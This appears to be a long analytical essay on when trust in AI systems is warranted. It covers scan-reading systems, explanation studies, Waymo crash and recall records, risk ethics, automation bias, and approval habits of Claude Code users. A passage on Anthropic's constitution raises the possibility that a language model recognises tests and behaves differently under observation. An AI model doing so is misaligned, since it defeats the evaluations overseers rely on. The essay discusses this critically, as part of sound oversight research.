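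Instinct probably works better for some machines than for others. An aircraft vibrates and makes noises, and a pilot soon finds out whether a suspicion was right. The scan reader produces only one of two words, and the radiologist may not learn for eight months that a result was wrong. Trying to break the system on old scans would help her because she would get the answers immediately, but she would learn only about the kinds of failure that someone had thought to test for.

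The most serious objection is that a handler may take the blame for the maker's fault. Wood says that AI systems can fail because of programming errors or bad training data, which dogs don't have. A handler who can't sense a mistake in the code can't be blamed for it, just as a dog handler can't be blamed for an illness that the breeder hid. Wood's handlers have more knowledge and influence than most operators, so it is fairer to hold them responsible. But he says little about the maker's share of responsibility, and a hospital could call its staff "handlers" without giving them the training and the right to refuse. It would be fairer to hold handlers responsible for the decision to use a system in a particular situation, and makers for faults that a well-trained handler could not have found.

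### What explanations add, and where they mislead

Wood thinks explanations may help a handler who already knows a system well, or may give her a false sense of security, and that experiments are needed to find out which. Recent experiments haven't tested handlers in his sense, but several have tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. The most informative ones measure separately how often people reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice, because anything that makes people agree more often will lower the first and raise the second.

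In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 cars, with advice from an AI system. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Half of the participants also got written explanations. Independently of this, half saw two additional verdicts from the system, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications.

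| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts too | 74.7% | 35.8% |

People given explanations made correct decisions about 3 percentage points more often because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. There was no sign that they became better at spotting its errors. The separate verdicts made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but only when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had made sure that agreement was no evidence of being right.

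These gains depend on how accurate the system is. If it had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, the explanations would have improved their decisions by only about 1 point, and the separate verdicts would have made them slightly worse. Even the group that saw everything was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% it would have reached by always following the advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin diseases. They then saw the system's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

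Most of the harm occurred when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. The physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously, since the system was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the others.

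Explanations can also fail to reveal a bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The paper recommends checking outputs over explaining them. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), designs that make people think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance but also make a system less pleasant to use.

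Some evidence favors explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped 4,302 people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. As the car experiment shows, though, people can improve overall without getting better at rejecting errors. A study described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is more relevant because it varied whether the advice was right. Clinicians who received explanations did better on a combined measure of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

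The kind of explanation seems to matter. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking system picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and explained how they led to its verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, quotes a participant who said reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. But a system that picked its evidence selectively could be very persuasive.

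*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies involving clinicians. Explanations that highlight parts of an image often made clinicians think better of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts looked more promising. However, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples.

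The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. The same paper cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations increased lay people's automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both findings make sense if people with little knowledge follow explanations more closely, and so gain more when the system is right and lose more when it is wrong. That would weaken the case for using explanations in place of expertise.

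### What would settle the question

Jacovi and Miller's three-step experiment could compare the different sources of trust. Researchers could give three groups of radiologists the same scan reader, one group with explanations, one with its test record, and one with a handler's training. After a few months, they would secretly make the system worse at one kind of scan, using old scans with known outcomes so that no patient was at risk. They would then see which group stopped following the wrong labels while still accepting the right ones. If the group with explanations clearly did best, that would support the view that responsible trust requires understanding. If the group with a handler's training did best, that would support Wood.

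Handlers would also have to do better than a simple audit. Suppose the hospital tests the system every month on 50 new scans with known tumours, and raises the alarm if the system misses nine or more. If the share of missed tumours rises from 10% to 20%, the audit has about a 69% chance of catching this in the first month. If the share stays at 10%, the audit would raise a false alarm about once every 17 months. If handlers noticed the change no sooner than the audit did, the hospital could save the cost of training them, at least for this kind of failure. A handler might still notice a problem with a rare kind of scan that the audit didn't include.

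No experiment can show whether the patient is owed a reason. Even if trust based on a good record turned out to be the safest kind, she might still want to know why the system missed her tumour. By the standard Zerilli and colleagues propose, the hospital could give her a fairly good answer without understanding the network. It could tell her that the system worked badly with images from the new scanners, and that nobody had retested it.

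## When trust is warranted although the dangers are poorly known

A hospital that has tested its scan reader on the new scanners still has to decide when its radiologists can stop checking the labels. If everyone knows the possible failures and how much harm each does, the hospital can largely calculate the answer. The decision is much harder when nobody has a full list of possible failures, as the record of driverless taxis shows.

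### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a case pays if, on average, it prevents a loss greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the system fails in a given case, d is the share of failures that the check catches, L is the loss from an uncaught failure, and c is the cost of the check. At the imaginary hospital, a missed case costs 100,000 euros, including what the patient loses. A check costs 20 euros and catches 80% of failures. The two sides are equal when p is 20 / (0.8 × 100,000), or 1 in 4,000, so the hospital can stop checking only if the system fails less often than that.

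At exactly this rate, the system would fail 25 times in 100,000 scans. Checking every scan would cost 2 million euros and save the same amount by catching 20 of the failures.

The result depends heavily on whose losses the hospital counts. If it counts only the compensation it expects to pay, and one injured patient in ten gets any, the average loss falls to 10,000 euros. The hospital would then stop checking once the system failed in only 1 scan in 400, and patients would bear most of the added losses. If the hospital counts patients' full losses but tired radiologists catch only 40% of errors, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,000. The hospital would then check less because its checks are poor, when giving radiologists more time per scan may be the better remedy.

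The formula also leaves out what the hospital learns from checking. Once the hospital stops checking, it can no longer tell whether p has changed. Checking one scan in fifty would cost an average of 40 cents per scan and still provide some of that information.

### How many cases without a failure

To use the formula, the hospital needs a value for p. If the system has not failed yet, the rule of three gives an upper limit. After n independent cases without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 4,000, it needs about 12,000 such cases.

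The 3 comes from asking how bad a system could be and still have a clean record by luck. With a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. A single failure raises the requirement from 12,000 cases to about 19,000.

The hospital may not have to wait for 12,000 new patients. If one scan in 200 shows a tumour, 12,000 scans contain about 60 tumours, and a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 scans means missing 5% of the tumours. The hospital could get roughly the same evidence from 60 old scans with confirmed tumours, as long as they resemble the scans it takes now.

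An excellent system can pass this test with few tumours, but one that is only just good enough will usually fail. A system that misses 4% of tumours meets the standard but has only about a 9% chance of getting through 60 tumours without a miss. To have an 80% chance of showing that this system's miss rate is below 5%, the hospital would need about 2,700 tumours.

### From scans to miles

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. There were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take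 about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum. Even if the cars' true death rate were a tenth of the rate for human drivers, the chance of a death within 275 million miles would be about one in four.

If the cars are only slightly safer than people, proving it takes much longer. Let h be the human death rate per mile and r the cars' rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence, the number of miles needed is

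n = r × (2.49 / (h − r))²

This comes to about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet, if the cars are 20% safer, and 215 billion miles if they are 5% safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far less driving. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

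Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before they put the cars on sale. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, as well as pilot projects in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They also wanted regulation that changes as evidence comes in, with scheduled safety reviews.

### What driverless taxis have recorded

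Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now almost covered the minimum distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance.

People have died in crashes involving Waymos, however. In San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. According to the television reporter Bigad Shaban, this was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian that August and threw him into the path of a Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

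Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths that careful drivers could not have prevented. If one death counts against the cars, the minimum distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully.

The figures are much clearer for less severe outcomes. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

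| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

These are a company's figures about its own product, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from crash reports for 2021 to 2024, and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but its crash rate was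 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries. A car without a driver has fewer people in it to injure, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. However, Waymo says it also counts injuries to people outside its cars. It also says that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the airbag figure shows about the same reduction as the injury figure.

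Someone who chooses a Waymo over an average human driver on a city street in Phoenix therefore has good evidence for that choice, even if she doesn't know how the car makes decisions. Passengers of other driverless services have much less evidence. The IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

### Where the record stops helping

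Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too little on them. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

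Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. It then recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human, and by the end of June it had updated their software. But on 5 November, three Waymos entered another construction closure, on US Route 101. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a video from the following day shows a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

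These events show several ways a good record can mislead, most obviously when conditions change. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not show how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes. Weather can also change conditions. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes a separate recall after an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and kept going. The cities in Waymo's comparison also get hardly any snow.

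After a software update, it is unclear how much of the old safety record still applies. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions because separating them would weaken the statistics. It could, however, count serious-injury crashes separately for each version. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version does better. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this might take only a few weeks. Few versions are likely to stay in use long enough for a similar test on deaths. Waymo relies instead on evaluating each version before release, but the construction zone problem came back in November despite the June update.

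A third problem is that copies of a system fail together. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, and seven of them made the same kind of mistake on one day. The rule of three requires independent cases, so a thousand cars with the same software can't be counted as a thousand cases. The hospital could easily wrongly treat its 12,000 scans as independent. If they came from 12 types of scanner, and the danger is that the system fails on a whole type, the hospital has tested only 12 cases. It can then be 95% confident only that the system fails on fewer than about 22% of scanner types.

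The hardest problem is harm that nobody thought to count. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymos were still illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempts to correct this. None of the crash rates above include a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child, or one that drives through a construction zone without hitting a worker. California would have had no reason to act if it had looked only at injuries.

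The rule of three can still help a little with unforeseen kinds of failure. If the hospital records everything odd that happens, and 12,000 cases pass without any new kind of failure, new kinds probably turn up less than once in 4,000 cases under the same conditions. But the hospital still can't tell how bad the next one will be, so it has no value for L. This method also misses any failure that nobody would notice.

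### Introducing technology as an experiment

When people cannot list the dangers in advance, they may still be able to limit the damage and learn quickly. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of such technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he draws on the ethics of medical research to propose 16 conditions for a responsible experiment. Four themes are especially relevant here:

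- Small steps. Developers increase the scale deliberately, so that early failures do limited harm and people can learn from them.
- Monitoring. Someone collects data on the risks throughout the experiment.
- Reversibility. People are able and willing to stop, avoid becoming locked into the technology, and undo the harm or compensate for it.
- Consent. The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.

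Waymo's move onto freeways met some of these conditions fairly well. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's cars had driven on California's highways for years before the company offered the public rides there. Both the company and the state were able to stop freeway rides quickly. Monitoring also picked up near misses, but it works only for events that someone has decided to record. This is one reason to map side effects in advance, as Kropp and Renner recommend.

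Reversing the decision may be harder for the hospital. It can switch the scan reader off in a minute, but if it has cut its staff, or its radiologists are out of practice, it may be unable to cope without the system. To be able to stop using it, the hospital would have to keep employing enough trained people, and that reduces the savings that made the system attractive.

Consent is the condition that driverless cars meet least well. A passenger agrees to the experiment by booking a ride, but someone repairing Route 101 has not agreed to it and can withdraw only by changing jobs. Asking every road user would be impossible, so approval by a public authority is probably the best substitute. It is weaker than consent because the authority can accept a risk on behalf of people who would have refused it.

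### Risks that the law permits

The doctrine of permissible risk, which underlies the principle of reliance in German criminal law, also lets society accept dangers without asking each person. Some careful drivers will still kill someone, but they commit no offence, because the law permits the danger that remains even when they take proper care.

Under the doctrine, a maker of automated systems isn't negligent merely because it sells a product knowing that some accident will eventually happen. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving similarly held that the state should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers. If they meet that condition, the commission said, the remaining unavoidable risks are no reason to keep them off the road.

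The permission covers only unavoidable dangers, meaning those that remain after proper care. Waymo's cars seem to have prevented dozens of serious crashes, but this would not entitle a company to leave a known and correctable fault in place. What counts as proper care also changes as people learn. An engineer who could not have foreseen the first time a car drove into a construction zone would have a much weaker excuse for a later one.

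The doctrine is less convincing when the dangers are unknown. Lawmakers who permit ordinary traffic know roughly how many people it will kill and can decide whether that is acceptable, but when they permit a new technology, they don't know what risk they are accepting. A permit that expires or covers only certain roads would come closer to a decision about a known risk.

### Being at risk from other people's decisions

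Statistics about average safety don't show who bears the risk and who chose it. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between people who make decisions about a risk, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it. One person can have several of these roles. Waymo makes the decisions and earns the fares. Its passengers benefit and are exposed. The construction workers are exposed and have little or no say, though they may benefit from safer streets elsewhere.

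Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause someone to fail in their ethical responsibilities to others. This includes wrongs that do no harm. A reckless driver who hits nobody has still wronged the people he endangered. On this view, the absence of injuries on Route 101 is relevant, but whether anyone wronged the workers also depends on what the company knew and whether it took reasonable care.

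People who cannot make decisions about a system depend on those who can. Douglas and colleagues borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory to describe how this dependence can go wrong when someone's decisions harm people who have no say in them. They argue that the decision-makers' ethical responsibilities keep dependence from turning into domination.

This seems too optimistic if the responsibilities are only ethical. A worker who relies on a company's conscience is still at its mercy, even if the company behaves well. She is better protected if she can complain to a regulator that can take the cars off the road. California's ban gave the workers some of this protection, though only after repeated incidents.

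The same analysis applies to the checking rule. When the hospital stops checking scans, its managers make the decision, the hospital saves 20 euros per scan, and the patient bears most of the risk. It is better to calculate with her full loss than with only the hospital's expected compensation. But even a correct calculation doesn't give her a say in the decision. The hospital could include patients on the committee that sets the threshold, and tell patients when no human will read their scans.

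### Extending a machine's freedom in stages

Some developers of general-purpose AI also propose to extend trust in small steps. Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, in training to shape how its Claude models behave. In it, the company writes that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. In the meantime, it wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have flawed values without being aware of it.

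The constitution ties trust to the evidence people have, which is close to what warranted trust means here. Even if Claude had good reason to believe that acting against human oversight would be right, the people around it could not see its evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway. The constitution also treats giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, which amounts to van de Poel's reversibility condition.

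A record of good behaviour is harder to interpret for a language model than for a car, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it does, even a thousand successful tests would be weak evidence about real use. Under its constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it, but people need independent evidence that it does.

The constitution sets no failure rate or number of cases that would justify the next step. Anthropic decides when trust has grown enough, and it benefits commercially when its models can do more. In California, by contrast, Waymo has to convince an outside authority before its driverless cars can return to the freeways. Staged autonomy would be more credible if someone outside the company set the test for each stage and could send the system back to an earlier one.

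### Conditions for warranted trust

The writers discussed so far agree on more of the conditions than their disputes about the word "trust" suggest.

| Condition | Agreed or disputed |
|---|---|
| The evidence comes from conditions like those in which the system will work | Agreed |
| Someone retests the system after every relevant change | Agreed, but it is unclear how much of the old record still counts |
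| Someone keeps looking for failures, including near misses and new kinds of harm | Agreed |
| People can stop the system and manage without it | Largely agreed, but expensive to maintain |
| Particular people answer for the decision to use the system | Largely agreed, but they disagree about who, and whether this includes blame |
| Those who supervise the system understand how it reaches its results | Disputed: Buddeberg requires it, Durán and Jongsma accept a good record, and Wood accepts long familiarity |
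| A better average record than people have is enough | Disputed: it leaves open avoidable dangers and who bears them |
| Those at risk have consented | Disputed: van de Poel wants them to have a say, while permissible risk lets society decide for them |

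## Whether people's trust matches a system's reliability

A hospital may know from good tests that its scan-reading system misses one tumour in ten, but this protects patients only if the radiologists trust the system's labels about as much as they deserve. Trust can be a basis for shared responsibility only if it matches reliability. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied whether it does, first with people running simulated factories and more recently with people supervising AI systems, and the results are fairly discouraging.

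### Too much trust and too little

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They treat reliance as a behaviour, which does not always match trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but be too busy to switch it on.

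Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" to mean trust that exceeds the system's abilities. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Lee and See use "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of the system's abilities, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

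Lee and See also ask how much trust changes when a system's abilities change (resolution), and whether people trust its parts or functions separately (specificity). If the radiologist trusts the labels equally on the old and new scanners, her trust may be right on average but too low for one group of patients and too high for the other.

### The pasteurising plant

In two classic experiments published in 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurising plant, choose between automatic and manual control, and rate how much they trusted the automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. When people trusted the automation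 more, they used it more and watched it less.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by John Lee and Moray that tracked trust over time. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater for 50 trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust fell after the faults and recovered only gradually. Later research found that a failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it.

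Muir and Moray concluded that trust in a machine begins as faith, then rests on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. This part of their work has not held up well. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their own earlier attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce this order. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The failed replication casts doubt on the sequence, but much less on the finding that visible faults reduce trust.

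A more general weakness of ratings is that they record only what people say. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Ten did not define trust, and nine measured it with questions the researchers had written for their own study. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 938 people who had watched a short video about facial recognition, and suggests treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. But the respondents never used the systems, and complete trust is excessive only if the system doesn't deserve it. Beltrão and colleagues also say it is uncertain how far such attitudes affect behaviour.

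People's trust sometimes doesn't match a system's reliability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. How people act when a system is wrong is therefore better evidence of whether their trust matches its reliability than their answers to a questionnaire.

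### Pilots and radiologists who follow wrong advice

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alarm, such as a new altitude that did not load correctly. The simulator also displayed a false engine fire message while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire, they said that such a message alone would not justify shutting down an engine. Some remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

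People make an error of omission when they miss something because the automation didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they act on a false message from it. Both kinds of error occur in radiology.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) tested errors of commission with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. They believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each, though the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

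| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared the radiologists' accuracy when suggestions were wrong with their accuracy when suggestions were right, not with their accuracy without suggestions, so part of the difference comes from the help that right suggestions gave. The system was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

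Missing the imaginary patient's tumour was an error of omission, and a 2026 study of ten British mammogram readers is closer to her case. They read 60 examinations unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases. The readers typically caught 71% of these cancers on their own, but only 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less with the tool (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), but this difference hardly seems enough to explain the fall. They may have seen the tumours and judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them.

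False alarms did not mislead the same readers, who correctly cleared patients more often when the tool marked something harmless than they had unaided. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms on brain scans cut inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings from 63% to 23% but did not change those of very experienced readers. An expert can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no particular spot to inspect when the system marks nothing. Experience may therefore protect patients least from the kind of error that harmed the imaginary patient. These studies were small and included many more errors than normal practice, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

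### Why a better system is harder to watch

People who expect a system to work tend to stop monitoring it, which researchers call complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues had volunteers fly a simple flight simulation by hand while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but 33% when it stayed constant. Mehrotra and colleagues cite similar concerns from 1980s research on operators, that consistently good performance could lead to "blind reliance" in people who don't fully understand the task.

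People also have fewer chances to learn what failure looks like when a system is more reliable. Suppose the radiologist reads 8,000 scans a year and 40 of them show a tumour. A system that misses 10% of tumours gives her four false "clear" labels a year, while one that misses 2% gives her fewer than one. She may not find out about any of them for months, and until then she counts each one as another success, so it can't lower her trust.

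This doesn't necessarily mean that patients are worse off with the better system. Suppose she catches 60% of the first system's misses but only 10% of the second's. Leaving aside tumours that the system flags and she dismisses, she and the first system would together miss 4% of tumours, while she and the second would miss 1.8%. But if the second system missed 5% of tumours on its own, she and that system would together miss 4.5%, a worse result than with the less accurate first system.

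The most reassuring evidence comes from a large Swedish trial of breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. People can therefore overtrust individual results and still get better results overall.

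The review also describes an early sign that Bainbridge's worry about lost practice may apply to medicine. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The comparison covered only a few months and was not randomised, so a change in the patients could partly explain the drop. If doctors' skills do decline, the right level of trust in the system changes too, because the doctors have become a worse alternative to it.

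### Wrong answers from newer AI systems

It is hard to count how often people accept a system's wrong answer, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. In some, an assistant based on a large language model suggested diagnoses as they talked. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. But doctors who could not see the suggestion made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The assistant's maker took part in the study.

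People also accepted a system's advice at high rates in experiments with other tasks. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people accepted most of the wrong advice. More scepticism would not necessarily have helped them, because when they overrode the system they were more than twice as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model was unsure of its answer and a human was supposed to help. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its two leading answers still adopted wrong ones more often than not.

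### Clicking "approve"

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, let developers observe trust in ordinary work. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can require its user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate could reflect well-calibrated trust. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read plans more critically. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

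Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may partly explain these figures. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. Still, a programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is in much the same position as the radiologist after a long run of correct labels.

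Experienced users let the agent do more without asking for approval. Blockchain News summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

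Automatic approval and interruptions alone don't show whether users are complacent or skilled. The Greek Courier's 2026 reprint of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just have learned to set it up the way they always wanted. Users who approve everything automatically also can't intervene except by interrupting. To tell whether these users' trust matched the agent's reliability, Anthropic would have to know how many of the agent's mistakes they caught and whether they interrupted more when it was going wrong.

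### What has been tried

The simplest remedy is to tell people how reliable the system is. This can correct the problem when people trust a system too little. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a study of a device for telling friend from enemy in combat, in which people who knew its reliability relied on it more than people who did not. This information seems to help less when people trust a system too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

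A system can also show its confidence in each case. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and his colleagues, people followed the system more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But their decisions did not improve, perhaps because they were no better than the system at the difficult cases. Better-calibrated trust improves decisions only if the person can contribute knowledge or judgment the system lacks when its confidence is low.

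Training on failures has had mixed results. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and her colleagues, some people experienced wrong diagnoses from an automated aid while learning to run a simulated life-support system. They later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could fail, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. General courses may do less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned worse than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from the effects of bad advice.

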